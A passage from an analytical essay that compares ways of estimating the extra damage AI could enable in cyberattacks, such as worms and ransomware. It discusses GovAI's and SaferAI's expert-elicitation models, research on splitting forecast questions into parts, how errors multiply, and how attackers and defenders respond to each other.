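where D is the damage it causes. The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one class attacks. Simply adding the five probabilities would count a year twice if two classes attacked in it.

Capability is itself the product of two estimates, one for developing the elite exploit and one for developing the rest of the worm. The table below gives the baseline medians in the order authors / experts / superforecasters.

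| Class | Estimated number | Willing to attack | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | 1 million | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| OC2, lone professionals | 10,000–100,000 | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| OC3, teams of about 10 | 100–1,000 | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| OC4, e.g. North Korea | 10–50 | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
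| OC5, e.g. China | about 5 | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

This takes 15 probabilities and one range for the damage, whereas SaferAI asked each expert for 50 estimates to cover a single kind of gang. The difference is partly because a worm, once released, does automatically what a ransomware gang does by hand, such as moving from machine to machine. But Halstead and Righetti also prefer simple models on principle when data are scarce, because readers can see which assumption drives the result and modellers have fewer choices that could tilt it unnoticed. They also warn that adding parameters makes it more likely that some are correlated, which amplifies errors. However, they cite evidence that splitting a question sometimes improves the answers.

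The model simplifies by assuming that all actors in a class are equally capable, so either all of them can write the worm or none can. That fits poorly with a scenario in which 25% of lone hackers can develop the exploit. Suppose five OC2 hackers want to release a worm, and each has a 25% chance of developing the exploit and an 8% chance of managing the rest, or 2% overall. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, if their chances are independent, but only 2% if they all succeed or fail together. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect they might have done better to include the number of actors as a separate factor, as SaferAI does.

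Multiplying Halstead and Righetti's median estimates gives a 4.2% yearly chance of an attack at baseline. If AI enabled 25% of OC2 hackers to develop elite exploits and changed nothing else, the chance would rise only to 5.8%, because 92% of those hackers would still fail to finish the worm. A large increase would therefore require AI to help them finish the worm too, or to help other classes of attacker. Halstead and Righetti expect that it might, since an AI model that can write elite exploits is probably good at programming in general.

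### The damage from one worm

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage factor themselves, because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of hacking. They estimated that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya around $10 billion, and argued that both could have been far worse. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher found how to switch it off. If infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, and nobody had been able to patch the flaw in advance, the worm could have reached all 400 million vulnerable computers in another 13 hours. At the same cost per infection, the damage would have been $3.9 trillion.

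Halstead and Righetti don't believe that figure, because companies would have disconnected their systems, and because once a worm has shut a company down, infecting the rest of its computers adds much less damage. In scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, a very severe worm causes losses of between $85 billion and $193 billion. For a worm today, Halstead and Righetti settled on a range from $10 billion to $150 billion. In the calculation with the respondents' answers, however, they used $1 billion to $150 billion, which lowers the typical damage considerably.

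### What each method gave

| Method | What it measures | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) | Survey wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step model | Added yearly damage from the first major worm | Roughly $1–10 billion | Roughly $1–10 billion | Second |
| Direct estimate | Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in 2026 | From about 12% to 41% | From about 5% to 15% | First |
| Direct estimate | Expected damage from all such worms in 2026 | From about $15 billion to $67 billion | From about $10 billion to $33 billion | First |

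The experts' and superforecasters' direct estimates agree fairly well on the relative uplift. The chance of a $10 billion worm rises by a factor of 3.5 in the experts' estimates and 3 in the superforecasters'. Total damage rises by factors of about 4.5 and 3.3, respectively.

The dollar amounts agree less well. According to the direct totals, the new capability would add $52 billion or $23 billion a year, compared with $1 billion to $10 billion in the step-by-step model. If a regulator allowed an AI model to add at most $500 million a year, an AI model with this capability would exceed the limit by either method. If the limit were $20 billion, it would exceed it according to the direct totals but not according to the step-by-step estimate.

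Part of the gap exists because the two methods estimate different quantities. Halstead and Righetti modelled only the first major worm because it would change the risk of later ones, either by prompting better security or by inspiring copycats. The direct total covers every worm in the year. At baseline, this difference can't matter much unless copycats are common. If worms strike independently and the chance of at least one in a year is 12%, the expected number is −ln(0.88), or about 0.128, so counting later worms adds only about 7%. The difference matters more with uplift, when attacks are more likely.

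### The baseline that the authors rejected

Halstead and Righetti compared the baseline estimates with the historical record. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage. That puts the chance of such an attack at about 13% a year and the average damage at roughly $1 billion a year.

The answers to the first direct question fit this record. Assuming that a worm above the $10 billion threshold would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline probabilities into expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $990 million for the median superforecaster. They judged the direct totals of $15 billion and $10 billion, which were about ten times the historical rate, to be implausible. They argued that smaller worms could hardly explain the excess, because a few very large attacks should account for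 most of the damage. They gave more weight to the other methods.

The same people answered both direct questions in the same wave, so the difference between broad and narrow questions can't explain this conflict by itself. Much of it probably comes from the most extreme outcomes, which the conversion of the first question excluded by stopping at $100 billion. To estimate the total, respondents gave probabilities for ranges of damage, and they could change the resulting mean if it didn't match their beliefs. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. Depending on the value chosen to represent that range, this answer contributes roughly $3 billion to $5.5 billion, or about a third to a half of the $10 billion total.

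Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so it is reasonable to distrust a total that depends on the difference. But the historical record is a weak reason to reject the total. If a few huge attacks account for most of the damage, a short record will often contain none of them. A worm that caused $150 billion in damage once every 30 years on average would add $5 billion to the average yearly damage, but a 17-year record would have a 56% chance of containing no such worm.

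The respondents' answers to the narrower questions don't clearly imply a lower baseline either. Multiplying the medians in the table above gives the following yearly chances of an attack if AI makes no further progress.

| Source of attack | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | Under 0.1% | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| OC3 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| OC4 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
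| OC5 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| **At least one class** | **4.2%** | **38%** | **26%** |

These figures are rough because the median for each factor may come from a different person and GovAI's simulations used whole distributions. If the range from $1 billion to $150 billion is a 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the damage per worm has a median of about $12 billion and a mean of about $39 billion. Expected annual damage is then about $15 billion with the experts' answers and $10 billion with the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti found these same totals implausible as direct estimates.

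The match is partly luck, since the waves and quantities differ. But it suggests that the model looks more moderate mainly because GovAI reports its median. Using the median damage per worm instead of the mean would reduce the two totals to about $4.7 billion and $3.1 billion.

The experts' 38% is hard to reconcile with history. At that rate, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing major attacks in only one of the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, unless the threat has grown a great deal since. The authors' own factors give a mean of only about $1.6 billion a year, which is much closer to the historical record. But they based their estimates of willingness partly on that record, so the agreement is not independent evidence that their model is right. For OC5 states, for example, they reasoned that one NotPetya in 26 years implies a risk of about 4% a year.

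### Similar totals from different attackers

Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement on the size of the risk but strong disagreement about individual factors, especially how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-tier attackers are. The experts gave a 35% chance that at least one OC5 state would release a worm within a year, while the superforecasters gave 5%. For OC3 groups, which include criminal gangs and terrorists, Halstead and Righetti estimated willingness at 4% and the superforecasters estimated it at 90%. Opinions also varied widely within each group. Some experts gave an OC4 state a 1–5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while several others put it above 50%.

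The experts and superforecasters reach baseline probabilities of 38% and 26% for quite different reasons. Most of the risk in the experts' estimate comes from the most capable states, while about four fifths of the risk in the superforecasters' comes from states and gangs one or two levels below those. This is the reverse of the hidden disagreement that worried Roger, in which experts agree on every factor but not on the total.

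The "broad agreement" is also weaker than it sounds. Halstead and Righetti use the phrase to mean that the groups' results usually lie within a factor of ten of each other, and each group's own 90% interval spans a factor of between 10 and 100. All the model's totals use the authors' figures for damage, so respondents could not disagree about damage. The authors also adjusted some of their own capability estimates to roughly match the survey where they thought the evidence was ambiguous.

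The disagreement about attackers may matter more to a developer than the agreement on the total. Halstead and Righetti asked how two alternatives to an unrestricted release would change the risk of a $10 billion worm. In the first, the developer keeps control of the AI model and trains it to refuse hacking requests. In the second, four large software companies and three vetted bug-hunting organisations get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

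Respondents' reasons depended on who they thought the attackers would be. They generally expected refusals to stop mainly OC1 and OC2 hackers, while more sophisticated attackers could get around the refusals or steal the AI model. Refusals could prevent much of the added damage if lone hackers cause most of it, but little if states do. A direct estimate of $67 billion fits either case, whereas the step-by-step model at least shows that a developer would first need to determine which attackers cause most of the damage.

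Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would give defenders enough time to fix so many flaws. Some also thought that releasing the AI model to everyone afterwards would cancel out the benefit. GovAI asked these policy questions only in the direct form, so the answers can't be compared with results from the step-by-step model.

### What 21 respondents can show

With only four experts in the second wave, a single answer can move the median a lot. For example, if they estimate a probability at 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, the median is 35%, but changing the 50% to 10% lowers it to 15%. GovAI also chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what cybersecurity experts in general believe, or of small differences between experts and superforecasters. The finding that both groups expect a large relative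 increase is better supported because it appears in the answers to both direct questions, though the same people answered both after reading the same draft.

Respondents had no chance to discuss and revise their answers, as they would have in a Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that its respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results more accurately than the experts had. This is a mild reason to prefer the superforecasters' 15% to the experts' 41% for a $10 billion worm, although predicting a laboratory trial is rather different from predicting a rare attack.

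Halstead and Righetti would now show respondents the full report, including their own estimates. This might pull the answers towards those estimates, but would make it easier to find out why people disagree. They regard the current figures as guides to the order of magnitude. Used that way, the figures support the claim that this capability would add billions of dollars a year to expected damage, but they aren't precise enough for a developer to know whether the right figure is $5 billion or $50 billion.

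Respondents also estimated when AI would reach the capability in the scenario. The report's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, while its section on future capabilities gives 2032 and 2030. All of these dates soon looked late, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call the forecasts conservative in light of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only a few months after the survey ended. They find it hard to rule out that a similarly capable model would already meet the threshold if it were free to download and had no safeguards. Forecasters had also underestimated progress on hacking benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

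The late dates don't invalidate the estimates of uplift, because respondents had to assume that the capability existed in 2026, even if they thought that was unlikely. The baseline is more outdated, because it describes a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025. A developer deciding on a release in December 2026 would need a new baseline.

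## Whether narrow questions get better answers than broad ones

SaferAI prefers narrow questions partly because experts in its workshops said they were easier to reason about. SaferAI also found the experts' answers to these questions much easier to bring together. Neither point shows that the answers were more accurate, since people can find a question easy and still get it wrong.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people to estimate quantities of the kind found in almanacs, either directly or in parts. According to MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, the subjects said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Yet splitting the questions did not significantly change the accuracy of their central estimates or the reliability of their ranges. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while totals calculated from the parts tended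 to be too high.

Kryś also cited research in favour of narrow questions, with the important caveat that it was old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model.

### The studies SaferAI cites

Kryś drew on a textbook about obtaining probabilities from experts, *Uncertain Judgements* by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), and on three works it cites. One of the three, O'Hagan's *Probability* (1988), is a general book on the subject rather than a report of an experiment.

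Another, Kleinmuntz and colleagues' *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), does favour splitting. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Suppose the question is whether a certain city has over a million inhabitants (A), and the related event is that it is a capital (B). The student estimates three probabilities, and the experimenters combine them:

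P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when students answered the same questionnaire again.

However, this formula takes an average, while SaferAI's multiplies a chain of steps. If a student gives 60% for B, 80% for A if B is true and 30% for A otherwise, the formula gives 60% for A. Changing the 80% to 60% lowers that result to 48%, so an error of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. In a chain of attack steps, the same change cuts the total by a quarter, however many other steps there are. Kleinmuntz and colleagues think their method works because combining the answers reduces random errors and makes extreme probabilities less common, but multiplying a long chain of probabilities gives much less protection against either problem.

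Kryś gave the remaining reference as "Weight et al., 1994", almost certainly a misspelling of Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994), *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*, which studied forecasts about snooker. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, who all worked on the study, later described its results in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009). Self-described snooker experts were more coherent than novices, meaning that their probabilities obeyed the laws of probability more closely. But people with more coherent answers were not better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

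Splitting a question and multiplying the answers guarantees a kind of coherence, but the snooker result is, if anything, a reason not to expect accuracy to follow. In later forecasting tournaments, people who reasoned more coherently also forecast better. That is a reason to recruit such people, but it doesn't show that splitting questions makes anyone more accurate.

An earlier study by Wright's group comes closer to SaferAI's task than any of the three references. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (1988), Wright, Saunders and Ayton had 36 students forecast real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. The students estimated the probabilities of some combinations of events directly, and the researchers also calculated those probabilities from the students' answers about the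 parts. The calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than the direct ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe suggest that the students may have pictured the problem differently from the researchers, so that the "simple" parts were not simpler for them. This could easily happen with SaferAI's experts. Someone who investigates ransomware may think about cases and gangs rather than MITRE ATT&CK tactics, and may have a better sense of how often whole attacks succeed than of how often privilege escalation does. The 2009 review recommends letting judges split a problem however they prefer, which is close to Roger's suggestion that experts explain a direct estimate with their own calculations. In the almanac experiment, parts chosen by the subjects worked no better or worse than those chosen by the experimenters.

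### Very large numbers

The best evidence for splitting a question into parts comes from quantities that people find hard to imagine. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students to estimate five such quantities, including how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others estimated the parts, which for tobacco included the population, the share of people who smoked and the number of cigarettes per day. In one class group, the median direct answer on tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103, while the median answer built from parts was wrong by a factor of 2.1. Overall, splitting the question did worse in only one of 13 comparisons.

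Nearly two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong tested whether this advantage depended on the size of the number. They gave ten problems to 280 people and found that splitting usually improved estimates of numbers in the millions or billions, but often worsened estimates of small ones. The table shows typical errors from both studies, where 1 means a perfect answer and 2 means half or double the true value.

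| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, split | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831 | 148 | 1975 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 | 1975 |
| American families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1975 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 1994 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 1994 |
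| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 1994 |
| Yearly immigrants from Argentina to the US | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 1994 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1994 |

(The 1975 figures are from one of three groups.)

Splitting the families question didn't help, even though the number was large, because people already had a good idea of the answer. Splitting helped a great deal with the postcard question, but the estimate was still wrong by a factor of 148, which is too far off to be useful. Splitting can also make estimates worse, as the Argentine question shows. People who split it started from the whole US population and had to reduce it to 2,800, and they disagreed about each part as much as others disagreed about the total.

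MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting should help when the total is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. The number of dollars lost to cybercrime is certainly large, but experts know published totals, such as the FBI's, so they are better placed to estimate it than a student is to guess the tobacco harvest. The parts are also less familiar than those in the experiments. Most people have some idea of the size of an average family, whereas SaferAI's three estimates of how many attacks a gang attempts in a year ranged from 150 to 400.

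The uplift is a ratio. An expert who thinks a new AI model would double the damage from ransomware is estimating an uplift of 2, which is easy to imagine. The experiments with huge numbers therefore give little reason to think that splitting the question would improve estimates of the uplift, even if it improves estimates of the baseline in dollars.

All these studies tested ordinary people, mostly students, and most of the questions were about facts rather than the future. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found very little research on multiplying probabilities in forecasts. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which reports some successes, such as separating a sales trend from seasonal changes. The review also warns that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the number of questions tires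 people out. SaferAI asked each expert for 50 estimates per round, each requiring four answers. Tiredness might explain why one expert gave the same value at all five benchmark levels.

Research on simple and complex forecasting methods supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In 2015, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the papers that allowed a numerical comparison, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. But they counted a method as simple if its users could understand it. By that definition, SaferAI's formula may be simpler than an expert's unexplained total, because a reader can follow it more easily.

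### How errors multiply

Suppose each of ten factors is uncertain by a factor of 2, so that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. The uncertainty of their product depends on how far the errors move together. If the errors are roughly lognormal, n factors that are each uncertain by a factor of f give a total that is uncertain by a factor of

F = f^√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

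where ρ is the correlation between the (logarithmic) errors of any two factors.

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the product of ten factors |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 |
| 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 171 |
| 1 (all move together) | 1,024 |

Independent errors partly cancel because some guesses are too high and others too low, but fully correlated errors don't cancel at all. Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the product about four times as uncertain as independent errors would. MacGregor's review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

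This kind of correlation can come from an expert's bias, since someone who overrates what AI can do will tend to overrate it at every attack step. The quantities themselves can also be correlated, because the number of attacks and the damage per attack may rise together as criminals respond to profits.

Whether to split a question into narrower ones depends on how good the direct estimate would be. If an expert can estimate the total to within a factor of 10, splitting it into ten independent factors helps only if the expert can estimate each one to within a factor of about 2.1. If the factors have a correlation of 0.2, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 1.5. If the direct estimate is good to within a factor of 3, each of the ten has to be within a factor of 1.4, even if they are independent.

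Some of SaferAI's factors are more uncertain than others. In its baseline for small-business ransomware, the number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, while the chance of collecting the data ranges only from 75% to 95%. If we treat all the ranges as independent and lognormal, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. The number of gangs accounts for over half of the variance of the total's logarithm, and the nine attack steps together account for only about a quarter. Knowing the probabilities of all nine steps exactly would reduce the factor from 12 to 9.

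Most of the questions in SaferAI's format are about attack steps. Asking them may be the best way to find out where AI helps attackers, but better answers would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the baseline total. SaferAI would need better evidence on how many gangs there are to reduce that uncertainty.

For the same baseline, expected damage is about $29,000 a year using the low end of every range and about $16 billion using the high end. Both results are very unlikely if the errors are independent, but less so if a single misunderstanding affects many of the answers.

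Murray and colleagues recognise a related problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% certain, the conclusion is only 60% certain. They say the problem partly applies to their own method, but believe that giving every factor a range and sampling from the ranges allows confident statements about the total. Sampling combines the stated uncertainties correctly if the model includes the right correlations, but it can't remove an error that the experts share.

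Using both methods and averaging the results may also be better than relying on one. If a direct estimate and a product of step-by-step probabilities are each uncertain by a factor of 9, and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of 4.7. In the almanac experiment of Henrion and colleagues, the two methods were biased in opposite directions, so averaging might have helped more. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because experts who answer both kinds of question will repeat some of their mistakes.

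### Why long chains can come out too low

Several writers argue that multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps reliably underestimates the chance of the whole. In a well-known example, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination and assumed a 50% chance for each, which gave him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so this one case doesn't prove that the method is biased, but there are reasons to expect that it is.

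People hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%, which can make step-by-step estimates too low. If an attacker's true chance of success is 90% at each of nine steps, the attack succeeds 39% of the time. An expert who cautiously answers 80% for each step implies a success rate of 13%. Each answer looks reasonable, but the combined estimate is too low by a factor of almost three.

Success at one step is evidence about the chance of success at the next. For example, a gang might have a 90% chance of success at each of five steps against the half of victims who are poorly protected, and a 30% chance at each step against the half who are well protected. The average chance at a single step is 60%. Multiplying five 60% chances together gives 7.8%, but the true success rate is 29.6%, nearly four times as high, because almost all the gangs that reach the later steps are attacking poorly protected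 victims. The correct probabilities for the five steps, each assuming success at all earlier steps, are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

SaferAI tells experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. This makes the narrow question harder than it looks, because an expert has to work out how the mix of victims changes along the chain, and few people would get from 60% to 89% by intuition.

A chain of probabilities also gives too low an estimate if it leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, Trump might have skipped one of Silver's stages, and a gang that fails to gain an administrator's rights might still find valuable files that any employee can open.

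The relative uplift is still correct if the bias is the same with and without AI, but not if AI changes the cause of the bias, for example by helping gangs succeed against well-protected victims.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out that combining the parts of an estimate magnifies any systematic error in them, whether an overestimate or an underestimate. SaferAI multiplies probabilities, which may be too low, by quantities such as the number of gangs, which may be too high, and these errors are unlikely to cancel out.

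### Missing branches and long lists

People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full tree gave about 8% to "all other problems". Others saw a tree without the branches for the ignition, the starting system and vandalism. They should have given about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but they gave it only 14%.

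This supports Roger's worry that a step-by-step model can look complete when it isn't. A cybersecurity expert who reviews SaferAI's nine scenarios may find them sensible without noticing how much damage they leave out. SaferAI makes this worse by setting the "leak" term to zero, which excludes unlisted routes. A larger leak term wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the experiment suggests that people would still set it too low.

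A direct question doesn't escape the effect. An expert who hears "damage from cyberattacks" may think of ransomware and forget about espionage. If the organisers mention espionage, the answer will probably rise. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains this by assuming that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

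P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of A brings more evidence to mind and raises its support, s(A). If the support is 2 for "a cyberattack will cause over $10 billion in damage" and 3 for the opposite, the judged probability is 40%. If naming worms, blackouts and ransomware raises the support for the attack to 3, the probability rises to 50%, although the event is the same. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%.

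Roger's question comes with a description of everything the AI model can do. A long list of alarming abilities could raise the estimate just by being long, so the organisers should describe the defenders' abilities in similar detail.

The choice of answer categories also affects the estimate. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that people who divide probability among categories lean towards giving each an equal share. The invented expert from earlier gave 50%, 35%, 13% and 2% to four ranges of damage, which made the mean $10.85 billion. If these are the expert's real beliefs but the answers move a tenth of the way towards an even split, the top range gets 4.3% instead of 2%, and the mean rises to $15.9 billion. Very large losses are unlikely but dominate the mean, so even a slight lean towards equal shares can distort it badly.

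This bias might have affected the MIT study, in which experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. They gave catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks an average of 21%, compared with the 20% an even split would have given. The experts surely did not divide the points evenly, since their answers varied between risks. Still, organisers could check for the effect by giving half of a panel different categories.

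Adding scenarios to a step-by-step model tends to raise its total, while adding steps to each scenario tends to lower it. Two honest modellers could therefore get quite different totals from the same experts.

### What agreement on the parts is worth

SaferAI's strongest point about consensus is that when a question is narrow, everyone pictures the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz's study supports this, since some apparent disagreements disappeared once a question was reworded to make it clear.

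Roger replied that experts who agree on the parts but not on the total must disagree with the organisers' model. They often do, but small differences on each part can also multiply into a large difference in the total. If one expert's answers are 20% higher than another's on each of ten factors, the two seem to broadly agree, yet their totals differ by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, even if both accept the formula and have the same scenario in mind. SaferAI's sampling would capture this disagreement because it keeps each expert's answers together.

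Closer agreement can also go with larger errors. In the 1994 experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong asked how many car accidents happened in the United States each year. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, and the true figure was 24.1 million. The split answers ranged more widely, from about 1.2 million to 63 million, but that range included the true figure. The researchers recommend choosing whichever method produces the narrower spread, which here would have meant using the less accurate direct answers.

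The example happens to favour splitting the question, but it weakens the case for using expert agreement to justify either method. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, respondents agreed more about the size of the risk than about the factors behind it, but that agreement doesn't make the total right either.

An easy way to find hidden disagreement would be to show each expert the total that follows from their own answers and ask whether they believe it. An expert whose answers imply $100 million a year might reply that $300 million seems more likely. The organisers could then ask whether one of the answers was too low or the formula had left something out. The expert could correct a low answer, and the organisers would learn of any omission in the formula, which further narrow questions would not have revealed.

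## Attackers and defenders who react to each other

Roger is most troubled that SaferAI's formula omits how attackers and defenders respond to what happens. More people attempt an attack if it pays well, and victims improve their defences if they lose too much money. The formula multiplies attackers, attempts, success rates and damage as if a change in one did not affect the others.

Suppose gangs make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Now suppose an AI model doubles the success rate.

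| Invented figures | Attempts | Success rate | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI model | 1,000 | 5% | $5 million |
| Success doubles and nobody reacts | 1,000 | 10% | $10 million |
| Attempts rise in proportion to success | 2,000 | 10% | $20 million |
| Defenders then halve the success rate | 2,000 | 5% | $10 million |

A fixed model gives the $10 million in the second row. The last row has the same total only because the two reactions happen to cancel out. With success back at 5%, an attempt pays no better than it did before, so gangs may then drop out until the damage returns to $5 million. The damage also depends on how quickly each side reacts. If the gangs take three months to double their attempts and the defenders respond after nine, the first year's damage is $15 million, three times the baseline.

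Attackers also run out of easy targets. Imagine 1,000 poorly protected firms, where an attack succeeds 20% of the time, and 9,000 well-protected ones, where it succeeds 2% of the time. Gangs that can tell them apart attack the poorly protected firms first, and get 200 successes from their first 1,000 attempts but only 20 from the next 1,000. Doubling the attempts then raises the damage by only 10%. If losses grew large enough, Roger expects that governments or AI companies might step in, which could end the growth.

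SaferAI's formula is less rigid than this suggests, because its experts estimate the number of gangs and attempts separately for each level of AI capability. They can therefore allow for gangs that join because attacks have become more profitable. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers waste less money when more attacks succeed, which might attract more of them. But to estimate the number of gangs, an expert has to guess how much the product of the success rates at all the attack steps will rise.

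SaferAI treats defence more restrictively, assuming that defences stay the same as AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a reason to expect defenders to lag behind, but they could still improve, so it doesn't justify holding defences constant.

### When an attack pays

A simple economic model shows why the number of attempts might jump. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), the attacker's expected profit from one attack is

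p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the target and C is the cost of the attack. The chance of success depends on what both sides spend. The paper expects AI to lower C, since automation saves attackers time and labour, and they can reuse abilities that developers built into AI models for other purposes.

By a rough calculation from SaferAI's baseline for small-business ransomware, an attempt earns about $10,600 on average, given a 6.4% chance of success and an average ransom of $165,000. A gang whose attempts cost $15,000 each would stay out, but it would join if AI either doubled the success rate or halved the gang's costs. The number of such gangs is unknown because, as Murray and colleagues note, criminals don't publish what their operations cost.

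The profit formula assumes that the attacker gains everything the victim loses. In SaferAI's scenario, the gang gets only about a fifth of the victim's loss, and the rest is the cost of recovery. If a policy cut the share of victims who pay from 30% to 15%, the damage estimated with SaferAI's fixed formula would fall by about 10%. But the gangs' income per attempt would halve, and many might give up, which would reduce the damage much further.

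However, SaferAI's simulated experts didn't expect each gang to make many more attempts. A rise in attempts in proportion to success is therefore also an assumption, and nobody in this debate has measured how attempts actually change with success.

### Past reactions

The history of computer worms is the best evidence in this debate that reactions can change the total. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses a dataset of 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017, 13 of them before 2005. Microsoft began regular patching in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. A year later, it changed the default update setting in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Attacks also took more work to prepare. In one sample of malicious programs, the average effort needed to write one rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

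The Conficker worm infected about 10 million computers in 2008, but the criminals behind it never used them for a major attack, apparently partly because they feared the police.

A forecaster who multiplied the risk factors of 2004 and assumed they would stay the same would have badly overestimated the damage from worms over the following decade. The evidence is imperfect, because the dataset relies on poor damage estimates and criminals may have abandoned worms for better ways to make money. The improvement also came only after several years of attacks, so a developer estimating the damage in the first year after a release would have little reason to expect a similar one that soon.

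Attackers can also react by changing their methods. The Clop ransomware group used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but Murray and colleagues report that it now increasingly just steals the data. SaferAI's small-business scenario covers only gangs that do both. If many gangs made the same change, the scenario's total would fall even if victims were no better off. Murray and colleagues conclude that people will have to keep updating such models and replacing some of them.

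### The same AI models in defenders' hands

An AI model that finds flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too. Whether this makes software safer depends partly on how many flaws each side finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses Garfinkel and Dafoe's (2019) result that further investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

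Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders search independently, and each side finds the same share. Attackers can use any flaw they find unless defenders have also found it and users have installed the fix.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all users install fixes | Usable flaws if half of the fixes go uninstalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
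| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

As AI improves, the program becomes more dangerous and then safer if all users install the fixes, but only more dangerous if half of the fixes go uninstalled. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* raises the same difficulty, arguing that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps companies only if they invest in defence.

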